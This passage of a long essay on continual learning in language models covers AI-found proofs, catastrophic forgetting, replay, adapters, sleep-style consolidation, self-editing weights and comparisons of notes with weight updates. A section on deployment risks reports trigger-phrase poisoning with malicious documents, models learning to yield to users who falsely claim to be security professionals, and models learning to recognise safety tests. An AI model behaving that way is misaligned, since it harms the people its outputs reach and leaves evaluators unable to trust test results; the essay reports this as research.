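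Byrnes would probably have predicted that result. But Talkie is small by current standards and was trained on much less text than a commercial model. It was also given sample programs, whereas Byrnes's hypothetical model would have whole textbooks and plenty of time to reason. A large model trained without linear algebra could behave quite differently, particularly after reinforcement learning on other kinds of mathematics.

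### New concepts in the proofs of autumn 2026

The AI proofs published since September 2026 test whether models can come up with concepts as well as absorb them. If the weights stayed fixed while OpenAI's model worked on the October results, as weights normally do, any new concept in those proofs had to develop within the model's context.

Many of the reactions describe old ideas used in unexpected places. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He told Proofs and Prompts that the trick appears in the model's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Henry Yuen had a similar experience that summer with a quantum computing question he had left open in 2016. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the AI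 proof starts from his paper and gets past its limitations with techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew already.

The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which excluded zeros with a real part above ⅞, also seems to rely on known ideas. Leech and colleagues tentatively rate its originality as "nothing much", although it contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. The paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the full hypothesis.

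In another October paper, the model's proof builds on two of its other theorems from the same release. The paper concerns whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers inside the fractions, and the new proof does not need one. Byrnes expects only real learning to produce a growing body of results that build on one another. This paper is some evidence of that kind of growth, but it is not conclusive because the theorems use concepts that mathematicians already had.

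The best candidate for a new concept is in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find solutions even slightly better than those from a standard method. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She thought the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code", a recursive way of representing information unlike the codes specialists had been using. She suspects that a more natural proof may exist. These were her impressions on the first night, but she was as well placed as anyone to recognise a familiar construction.

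The paper was so badly written that Moshkovitz then asked Astra, OpenAI's released model, for a sensible statement of what one part of the construction achieves. Astra put it together from claims scattered throughout the paper. It almost certainly had not learned the new code in training, so it worked out something useful about an unfamiliar concept from the context window. This falls short of extending the theory, but Astra could not have done it without understanding some of the paper.

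The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to assess. In March Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. He sorted the steps of this proof and four other computer-checked proofs, three of them found by people, into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. That seems to fit Tao's second possibility. But Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically by their names into fields based on existing papers, so a step from a wholly new field would still have been placed in one of the 35.

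Nobody has understood the proof well enough to rule that out. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would run to some 60,000 pages in ordinary prose. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Some critics take this as a failure of the AI proofs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that these do not. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly regards human understanding as the real product of mathematics and theorems as its residue. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but that doesn't settle whether a model formed a new concept, since it could have formed one that no person has yet grasped.

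Byrnes was talking about useful new concepts, and one proof does not show that a construction is useful elsewhere. Matrices matter because people in hundreds of fields think with them. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), a mathematician describes one of his own best theorems as surprisingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right, and good preliminaries are what the AI proofs have least clearly supplied. Byrnes's claim about concepts is already weaker than it was in March, and it will be wrong if other mathematicians or models start using the new code from the Unique Games proof on different problems.

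### The weakest premise

Of the steps in Byrnes's argument, the most doubtful is that a model has to understand a whole stack of concepts within one pass before it can write a useful token. Take a model that has never heard of matrices and wants to know whether $(1, 1)$ is an eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model can look up how to multiply a matrix by a vector, then compute the first entry as $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$ and the second as $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$. It can then look up the definition of an eigenvector, check that $(3, 3)$ is three times $(1, 1)$, and answer that $(1, 1)$ is an eigenvector. Each token requires little more than one definition and some simple arithmetic.

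Byrnes would call this following rules without understanding, as a person could carry out a program's instructions by hand without knowing what the program was for. That is a fair description of the example, but research also involves many small steps, and it is unclear how many of them require a researcher to have the entire theory in mind. Choosing which theorem to try to prove probably does, but checking a special case usually does not.

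His experiment could measure this if the questions varied in how many layers of new definitions they required. Suppose a model trained without linear algebra could use unlimited written reasoning and did well on questions that needed two layers of new concepts, but failed whenever they needed six. If a similar model that had learned the subject in training answered all of them, that would be good evidence for M3. If the gap between the two models closed as the first wrote more, that would be strong evidence against M3, even for new fields.

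## Updating a model's weights after release

If notes cannot do everything that changed weights do, developers could keep updating a model's weights after release. Premise M4 is that this does not work well enough. A single update by fine-tuning is routine and often takes only minutes. But an assistant that learned from its job would need hundreds or thousands of updates, each based on whatever happened that day. After all of them, it would still need to do everything it could do at first and be able to learn more.

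### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that trains on something new often gets worse at what it learned earlier, sometimes drastically. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on an old task and $g_{\text{new}}$ the gradient on the new data. One step of gradient descent on the new data, with step size $\eta$, changes the old loss by approximately

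$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, (g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}})$$

If the gradients for the old and new tasks point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and training on the new task also lowers the old task's loss, as when learning Spanish helps a little with Italian. If the gradients are perpendicular, the old loss barely changes. If they are opposed, each step on the new task raises the old loss.

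For a network with only two weights, where $g_{\text{old}} = (3, 1)$, $g_{\text{new}} = (-2, 3)$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the dot product is $-6 + 3 = -3$. One step lowers the new loss by about 0.13 and raises the old loss by about 0.03. A single step like this is worthwhile, but training on the new data does not correct the rise in the old loss, so the damage can build up over thousands of steps.

One early remedy, elastic weight consolidation (2017), estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. This works only while enough unimportant weights are left for the new task.

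### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In the standard demonstration, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of image apart. It got 89% right on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. They measured accuracy on the task the network had just practised, so forgetting cannot explain the decline.

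This happens partly because some units stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training makes that input negative for every example, the unit's gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can no longer revive it. Dohare and colleagues kept their network learning by continually resetting a few little-used units to new random weights.

### Lampinen's case that both problems have weakened

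In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems. Most older experiments trained small networks on many tasks, whereas a modern language model goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on very different data, and improves. This training would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned before or left it unable to learn more.

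Size is a large part of the explanation. Gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular in wider networks, so they interfere less. Simple geometry suggests why, since the cosine of the angle between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.00003 for a billion. Real gradients are not random, but a bigger network still has more room for unrelated updates. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size.

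Networks often forget less than their test scores suggest. Lampinen cites work in which a network's score on an old task had dropped, but its earlier layers still held the information for that task, so retraining the output layer recovered much of the lost ability. Weight decay and layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers a layer produces) help preserve plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Some researchers attribute the loss of plasticity to the abrupt switches between tasks in the experiments.

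The argument from training pipelines is convincing for a few large, planned stages, where developers choose the data, can mix in older material, and can discard a result they don't like. Learning from live use would involve many more stages, with data that nobody had chosen.

Lampinen thinks the larger gap is in how much earlier learning speeds up later learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve her grasp of the old ones. Language models are much less reliable at this, despite all the tasks they have trained on. This bears directly on M1, because a large part of an experienced worker's advantage is that she learns new things quickly. A model that never forgot anything would still lack that advantage if its thousandth lesson took as long to learn as its first. Researchers developed most of the methods below to prevent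 forgetting, and they seldom test whether learning gets faster.

### Replay

The simplest protection is to mix old examples in with the new ones. In the two-weight example, adding the two gradients lowers the old loss by about 0.07 instead of raising it by 0.03. The new loss falls by 0.10 instead of 0.13, so the new examples take a little longer to learn. This also requires keeping old examples or being able to produce similar ones.

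Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, wrote sets of facts into language models one after another. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. Replaying a sample of the earlier material during each update raised this to 84.8%. But a model trained on all 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them, compared with 31.0% for a model updated in sequence with replay. Without replay, the sequentially updated model recalled about a fifth as many facts as the model trained on all of them at once.

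Many released models store each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 values, so an interval of possible weights rounds to the same stored value. Liu and colleagues move each weight only within its interval, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released file exactly. Subtracting the update also removes it. They issued a newly rounded file after every second set of facts to make room for more facts.

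In two runs of this kind with a model of 8 billion weights, replay nearly eliminated forgetting, and the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But it clearly lost plasticity, the ability to learn new material. Its score on each new set, measured just after training on that set, fell from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other. The narrow intervals may have contributed to this loss, so a model might not lose plasticity as fast in ordinary training.

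### Low-rank adapters and sparse memory

A low-rank adapter leaves the original table of weights $W$ alone and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a square layer 8,192 numbers wide, $W$ has about 67 million weights. If $B$ is 8,192 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 8,192, the adapter has rank 16 and only 262,144 weights, 0.39% as many. Developers can store it separately, swap it for another or delete it. But every input still passes through the adapter, so it can disturb behaviour unrelated to what it was trained on.

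Sparse memory fine-tuning is meant to prevent a model from losing old knowledge as it learns new facts, by changing weights that other inputs rarely use. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave a model a layer with a very large table, of which each token uses only a few entries. The method trains only the entries that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does. The model learned new facts equally well with this method, ordinary fine-tuning and a low-rank adapter. But its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with the adapter and by 11% with sparse memory.

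Which weights a method changes therefore seems to matter more than how few it trains. Confining changes suits isolated facts particularly well, since a fact can be stored in a few entries. A new way of reading contracts would presumably have to affect a lot of old behaviour, so a method that confines changes may also limit the usefulness of such a lesson.

### Moving context into weights

A model can often do tasks with the right text in its context window that it cannot do without it. Self-distillation trains the model without that text (the student) to match the same model with it (the teacher). For example, the teacher might be given a problem and a worked solution, while the student is given only the problem. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's at the same point. Because the student trains on its own answers, it tends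 to forget less than it would if it imitated answers from another source.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of self-distillation with other methods. Self-distillation raised a 1.7-billion-weight model's score on one mathematics competition from 34.5% to 40.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.1%. An 8-billion-weight model's score fell slightly, from 68.1% to 67.4%. The paper also describes research that found a drawback. The teacher has seen the solution and never sounds unsure, so the student learns to stop expressing doubt, and its performance on unfamiliar problems can drop by as much as 40%.

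Test-time training updates a model's weights for the specific problem it is given. If a puzzle comes with three solved examples, the software turns them into a small practice set and briefly trains the model on it before the model answers. On a small set of visual puzzles, this raised a 1-billion-weight model's score from 0% to 10%. A later method, SEAL, uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to write its own practice material, and reached 72.5%.

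Google's Titans design builds test-time training into the model through a small network that adjusts its own weights as text comes in, making larger changes for more surprising text. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, Titans stayed above 90% on a test that requires combining facts scattered through a million tokens, after fine-tuning for that test. Its largest version had only 760 million weights. The adjustments normally last only as long as the text that caused them, so this is closer to a better context window than to lasting learning.

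Training a separate adapter for every document is slow. Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI (2026), uses a second network that reads a document and produces an adapter in a single pass. Sakana trained that network on many documents so that a model with the adapter would answer as if the text were in its context window. With the adapter, the model could find a planted fact with near-perfect accuracy in texts more than four times as long as its context window. Finding one fact is an easy test, but the speed matters for an assistant that has to absorb dozens of documents a day.

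### Nested Learning and Hope

Google researchers have gone furthest in redesigning the model itself. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) observe that a standard language model has only two speeds of memory. Attention adapts to every new token but loses everything when the context ends, while the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the lasting knowledge, never change after training. The researchers propose adding parts that change at various rates between these two extremes.

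In their design, a chain of feed-forward blocks replaces each ordinary one. Block $\ell$ collects gradients over a stretch of $C_\ell$ tokens and then makes one update:

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta_\ell \sum_{t=1}^{C_\ell} \nabla L_t(\theta_\ell)$$

A fast block might update every 1,000 tokens, a slower one every 5,000 and the slowest every 10,000. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. The slower blocks retain some of what it loses, and because training links the blocks' starting weights, part of this can return to the fast block. Only a small share of the weights updates at any moment, which limits the computation required.

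Hope combines this chain of blocks with a version of Titans that also learns how to change itself, including what to store and how strongly. A second version, Hope-Attention, keeps standard attention and adds only the chain. Developers can convert an existing model to Hope-Attention by using the model's trained feed-forward layers as starting points. Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights this way, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens.

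The converted models learned to sort text into a growing number of categories, such as the 77 kinds of request that a bank's customers make. They did better than the same Llama models using only in-context learning, and better than elastic weight consolidation. A harder test used Kalamang, the language in the grammar-book experiments, and Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China. The models studied one language and then the other before translating from both. With only in-context learning, they lost most of their gains. Each extra level of memory helped, and a version with three extra levels did almost as well as in-context learning had done with one language at a time.

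Hope models trained from scratch had 760 million or 1.3 billion weights. The larger one averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. It was much worse at exact recall, scoring 14.8 to the transformer's 61.4 when it had to pick out one of many similar entries in 16,000 tokens. Hope-Attention, a version that uses attention, scored 60.8, so a practical system would probably keep attention and add the slower memories to it.

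After fine-tuning, Hope could also answer questions about facts scattered through ten million tokens. An agent producing 300,000 tokens a day would take about a month to write that much. But most of the test's text is filler, and the questions concern a few simple facts. A month of real work contains many more things to remember, some of which contradict each other.

### The sleep method

A fixed set of blocks eventually runs out of capacity. Sometimes every block also updates at once, as the three above would at every 10,000th token, and then no slower block holds a copy that is safe from being overwritten. The 2026 sleep paper from Behrouz and colleagues adds periods in which the model takes in no new material and reorganises what it has. This process has two stages, loosely modelled on deep sleep and dreaming sleep in people.

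The consolidation stage takes place just before a block is due to overwrite itself:

1. The software calculates the block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small low-rank set of new weights to the next slower block.
3. The model as it stands becomes the teacher. The student is the same model with the update applied and the new weights switched on.
4. Training changes only the new weights, until the student behaves like the teacher.
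5. The software applies the update and clears out any extra weights that the faster block had received in earlier sleeps.

The new weights have to make up for whatever the update would have erased. The student learns partly by self-distillation and partly by reinforcement learning, in which it sees the beginning of a passage by the teacher and tries to continue it. The reward depends on whether the continuation has the same meaning as the teacher's and how close its wording is. In practice, the developer creates the spare weights in advance and leaves them switched off. The supply of spare weights is finite, and no slower block exists to take over the contents of the slowest one.

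Google's dreaming stage builds on SEAL and changes the model's weights, unlike the features of the same name from OpenAI and Anthropic, which organise written memories. The model writes practice examples with some source material in its context. Each layer also uses a random component to make unexpected combinations more likely. The software keeps the examples that would change the weights most, plus a few chosen at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each one. If a copy then does better on the task, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar examples.

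Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage that was no longer in front of it:

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method, four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |

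Ordinary fine-tuning on the passages taught the model almost nothing usable. Most of the improvement came from practice material the model wrote itself, and SEAL had already achieved nearly 15 of the 17 points gained on single passages. Consolidation seems to help more when there is more to retain, since its lead over SEAL grew from 2.2 points with one passage to 3.0 with 200.

On the visual puzzles, the sleep method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80%), compared with 29 (72.5%) for SEAL. The test had eight puzzles with five attempts at each, and it excluded puzzles that such a small model could not solve under standard settings. In mathematics, the sleep method raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 73.8% to 79.2% on one competition and from 68.1% to 69.0% on another. Each training step of the sleep method took about four times as much computing as a step of ordinary fine-tuning,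 but ordinary fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores.

The results are consistent and the mechanism makes sense. But the models had between 1 and 8 billion weights, while the largest commercial models have over a trillion. Lampinen's argument suggests that models that large would forget less. The longest series of lessons was also short compared with a job, and nobody has shown that a model put through a sleep phase every night for a year is better at its work at the end.

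### Models that edit their own weights

All of these methods use gradients to decide how the weights should change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues blocked gradients. They gave a model access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice math problems, and a programming tool. The model could look for a cause of its mistakes, write a small program to change the weights, and compare its answers before and after.

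In one session, a model with 27 billion weights found that most of its failures were answers that ran out of space. It compared its internal activity in those answers with its activity in answers that finished, and found a direction $u$ in which the two differed. It then weakened that direction by 5% in one layer:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions in which the model had to test its edit on reserved problems before submitting it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems the model had never seen. It changed one setting in the same way in every layer of one type. That setting affects how quickly the layer's running memory fades.

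Smaller models in the same family could not do this. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew its edits after they ruined its answers, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion model could also partly repair a copy of itself after the researchers overwrote some of the weights with noise. The damaged copy solved none of the problems before the repair and 33% after it, compared with 58.5% for the original.

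This is a remarkable ability, but so far it is closer to fixing a fault than to learning a job. The best edit helped mainly by letting more answers finish within the limit, and the model learned no new mathematics. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. If larger models can find and store new skills in the same way, M4 will be much harder to defend.

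### Choosing what to learn

In experiments, models learn from clean lessons, but a working day offers a mix of good and bad ones. If a lawyer rewrites an assistant's draft, the draft may have been wrong, the client may have changed his mind, or the lawyer may prefer shorter sentences. The assistant must also choose what to learn before it knows what will come up next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes the same problem for written memories, but a wrong choice is harder to find in the weights than in a note.

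Dreaming does not remove this difficulty, because it rewards practice material that improves a test score, and somebody has to supply the test. Questions about an encyclopedia passage are easy to write, but nobody has a ready-made test for whether an assistant now understands a client better. The same shortage of easy checks makes D3 plausible for much expert work.

Training can also appear to succeed, judging by the loss, when the model has learned very little. Liu and colleagues taught a model about eight software libraries, one at a time. The training loss fell normally in every case, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 points on the library the model already knew best, compared with 10.7 points on the unfamiliar ones.

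One reader, replying to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, suggests that models may learn poorly from experience because their training data contains few examples of people doing so. Books and web pages rarely contain a long record of someone failing, getting feedback and improving. If so, developers could collect or generate such records, though at some expense.

### Separate weights for each user

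Providers save money by answering many people at once. To produce the next token for 100 users, a chip can read the shared weights from its memory once and use them for all 100. With a separate model for each user, it would have to read 100 sets of weights. Adapters greatly reduce this extra reading. With each adapter at 0.39% of the model's size, 100 of them add about 39% to what the chip reads. For a one-terabyte model, each customer would need about 4 gigabytes of storage instead of another terabyte.

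That solution suits methods that train adapters, but it suits Hope much less well because almost all of Hope's weights can change during use. Large companies are the most likely first customers. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes probably would not pay for a customized model, but a firm that pays a senior engineer over $200,000 a year might well pay for one that has learned its code, documents and working practices.

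### Privacy and poisoned feedback

A model can reveal text from its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers. A shared model that learned from every conversation might repeat one customer's secrets to another. Keeping a separate adapter for each customer would prevent most of this, and deleting an adapter would delete what the model had learned from that customer. Removing a single fact from shared weights is much harder, and nobody can do it reliably.

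Learning from users also gives strangers a way to influence the model. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion weights produce nonsense when they saw a trigger phrase. The number needed did not grow with the size of the model or its training data. The researchers put the documents into the pretraining data, so the experiment does not show how many false corrections would corrupt a model in use. But the result is worrying for a system that lets anyone contribute.

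A model can also learn the wrong lesson from honest users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses a request about hacking. The user replies that she is a security professional, and such claims are usually true. If 95 out of 100 people who insist are legitimate, a model that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give in, and it will then also help the five who are not.

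### Safety tests that go out of date

Developers and government institutes test a model before release and assume the public will use the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that this assumption fails once the weights change with use. A model's refusal of dangerous requests depends on the same weights as everything else it does, so later learning can erode it. Testing the model constantly would help, but a model that learned from its tests might learn to recognise them.

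The initiative suggests that developers limit how far a model may drift before they have to retest it, and keep detailed logs of what it learned. They could also separate the parts that control safety from the parts that learn, or monitor those parts directly. None of these safeguards is ready for use. The size of a change may also be a poor guide to its effect, since the best self-edit in the November experiment was one small adjustment repeated across layers, and it changed the model's accuracy by several points.

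The four-bit method of Liu and colleagues addresses part of the problem, because the owner can always return to the exact file that passed its tests. They do not claim that those tests apply to the updated model, and in their own results a full series of updates lowered the model's score by 13.7 points on a common-sense test unrelated to the facts it was learning.

### Systems that already learn from use

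Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion program, is the clearest case of a commercial model whose weights keep changing in response to live use. Its developers can update it within hours. It avoids most of the obstacles above because it has one narrow skill, users accept or reject its suggestions within seconds, and everyone shares the same weights. The developers also release each update as a new version, so they have a chance to test it first.

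Developers of the largest general models have described nothing comparable. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* stated at the start of 2026 that no frontier model could learn in its weights while in use. On 27 October, in Google Research's *The sleep framework*, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni still wrote that language models "remain largely static" once deployed. M4 accurately describes those products, but it is weaker as a claim about what is possible, since replay, sparse memory and sleep all reduce forgetting considerably in small models. Starting an assistant for one law firm, with its own adapter and a nightly update that somebody tests each morning, would require no new scientific idea. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether such an assistant would still learn well a year later.

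## Notes and weight updates tested on the same tasks

Researchers who study notes mostly compare them with other notes, and researchers who study weight updates mostly compare them with other updates. The tasks, models and feedback all differ, so the scores reveal little about M3, the premise that notes and context cannot do what changed weights do. Several experiments in 2026 tried both on the same tasks. The broadest, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights:

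- **Prompts.** GEPA and ACE, which rewrite the model's instructions or add to a playbook of advice.
- **Training on examples.** Ordinary fine-tuning, and SDFT, which also pulls the new model's predictions toward those of its previous version.
- **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO, and SDPO, which trains on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers.
- **Compressed context.** Cartridges, which trains a reusable stretch of key-value cache for each stage, and In-place TTT, which adjusts some weights to each input and then resets them.

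### Backward and forward transfer

In each test the model learns in stages, and the researchers score it on every stage's task after each one. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after stage $i$, with $a_{0,j}$ the score before any learning. For $K$ stages, backward transfer is

$$\frac{(a_{K,1} - a_{1,1}) + (a_{K,2} - a_{2,2}) + \dots + (a_{K,K-1} - a_{K-1,K-1})}{K-1}$$

and forward transfer is

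$$\frac{(a_{1,2} - a_{0,2}) + (a_{2,3} - a_{0,3}) + \dots + (a_{K-1,K} - a_{0,K})}{K-1}$$

Backward transfer compares the final score on a task with the score just after the model learned it, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer shows how much earlier stages helped with a task before the model had trained on it. Suppose the scores are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
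| Before learning | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| After stage 1 | 60 | 33 | 20 |
| After stage 2 | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| After stage 3 | 45 | 50 | 60 |

The score on task 1 fell from 60 to 45 and the score on task 2 from 55 to 50, so backward transfer is $(-15-5)/2 = -10$. Before each task's own stage, the score on task 2 had risen from 30 to 33 and the score on task 3 from 20 to 25, so forward transfer is $(3+5)/2 = +4$.

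Neither number measures how good the model is. Task 1 still ends above its starting score of 40, and a method that taught the model nothing would get zero on both.

### Four kinds of change

In the test of new domains, the model received 500 examples of calling software tools, then 500 financial calculations, then 500 biology questions. With GEPA, the finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. With ACE, the score also rose and then fell, but slightly less sharply. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

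GEPA's loss comes partly from the test's rules, because the method carried forward only one prompt and each stage rewrote it. A developer could save the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions. Each task also required a different answer format, and answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the lost marks may have come from formatting errors.

The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good method would learn the new facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones. The test scored answers from 0 to 1 based on the words they shared with the correct answer. GEPA had the best score of any method on the last set of changed facts, 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that change weights. It averaged 1.6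 points above the original model on changed facts, with a peak of 6.2, and its score on unchanged facts did not fall as it improved.

Most of this apparent damage disappeared in a cleaner version of the test. The researchers removed the many "changes" that were just reformatting or reordered lists, and they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then did no harm to the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the final set, compared with 0.17 for the original model, a small gain that still favours reinforcement learning.

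In the test of slow drift, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GEPA, ACE and GRPO all got worse at predicting future years. Share prices are noisy, so GRPO often rewarded bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from around 50% to 62%. But the 62% comes from a single future year with 50 test reports, and random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time, so I would not rely much on this result.

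In the last test, which is the most like a job, an agent worked in a copy of Gmail on chains of one, three, five or ten steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email. An ACE playbook improved a 32-billion-weight model's results at every length, most of all on three-step chains, where success rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains and from zero to 6.7% on ten-step chains.

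These two results can't be compared directly, since the models differed and only one had a teacher. The playbook had no separate set of test chains, so it may have contained advice about the chains it was tested on. Long chains are also hard because every step must succeed. If steps succeed independently, a 46.5% success rate over three steps implies about 77% per step, and only 8% over ten steps.

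All four tests used small models, and Qwen3-8B ran without its reasoning mode, in which it writes out its thinking before answering. In the first three, the methods that train on examples or by reinforcement also got very little training, with one pass over 500 examples per stage, or about 16 weight updates. The results show that the best method depends on the kind of change, but they don't establish a general ranking.

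### Staying in one environment

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to M1, the premise that the best work rests on long learning within a job. Like a worker who stays in one job, each agent did a series of related tasks in one place: a software library, a set of file-management tools, a simulated laboratory or a financial database. The agent, built on a 9-billion-weight model, made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted toward the score. Afterwards it could keep records of its attempts in context, train a low-rank adapter on them with GRPO, or do both.

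| Success rate | Software library | File tools | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

The context rows keep only records of successful attempts, which was the best of four rules for choosing records. Context alone gained 20.6 points, while weight updates alone gained 8.2. Adding weight updates to this context gained another 2.2 points, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the averages. When the context also included failures, GRPO added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 series of tasks. Self-distillation was less useful, and by itself it lowered the average to 27.1%.

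With past attempts in context, an agent spent less time looking up information it had already found, but it also skipped checks it still needed. On the database task, it increasingly submitted repairs without first running a query. Adding weight updates with GRPO restored the queries and kept most of the effort saved elsewhere. So training may be better for instilling habits, and context for supplying facts about an environment. Instructing the agent to run a query before each repair might also have worked, but Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test this.

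This is fairly strong evidence against M3 for short periods in a familiar kind of environment. But each series had only 21 to 44 tasks. Weight updates did slightly better than context on the database, which had the longest series, and nobody knows whether their lead would grow over several hundred tasks.

### Training the prompt and the weights together

Tiwari and colleagues combine written feedback with reinforcement learning, treating the prompt as fast memory and the weights as slow memory. In the main version of their method, GEPA rewrites a set of four or eight prompts after every six weight updates. The method divides the model's attempts at each problem among these prompts, then reinforces the most successful attempts, whichever prompt produced them.

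An 8-billion-weight model trained on fact-checking, then on predicting the output of programs, then on physics, with 200 updates for each. In the second stage, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%. The model retained the fact-checking task about equally well under both methods, so the difference was in plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks.

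Two standard remedies, replaying old examples and penalising drift from the original model, did not fix the stall. Optimising the prompt once at the start of each task fixed most of it. At the end of the whole run, that version scored 34.2% on the programs, compared with 40.6% for the combined method and 20.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. With the tasks in reverse order, the combined method did better on average but slightly worse on fact-checking, the last task in that order.

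How much the trained weights and the evolved prompt each contributed depended on the task. In a separate fact-checking run, they scored 21.2% together, while the weights alone scored 11.6% and the prompt alone 10.6%. In mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from the weights. The weights and prompt can also become dependent on each other. On program prediction, the weights from the combined method scored only 25.1% without their prompt, compared with 38.1% from ordinary reinforcement learning.

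Tiwari and colleagues also tried to move the prompt's benefit into the weights by self-distillation. Self-distillation beat the prompt alone but levelled off well below the combined method, so a developer can't assume that it will transfer everything useful in a set of notes to the weights.

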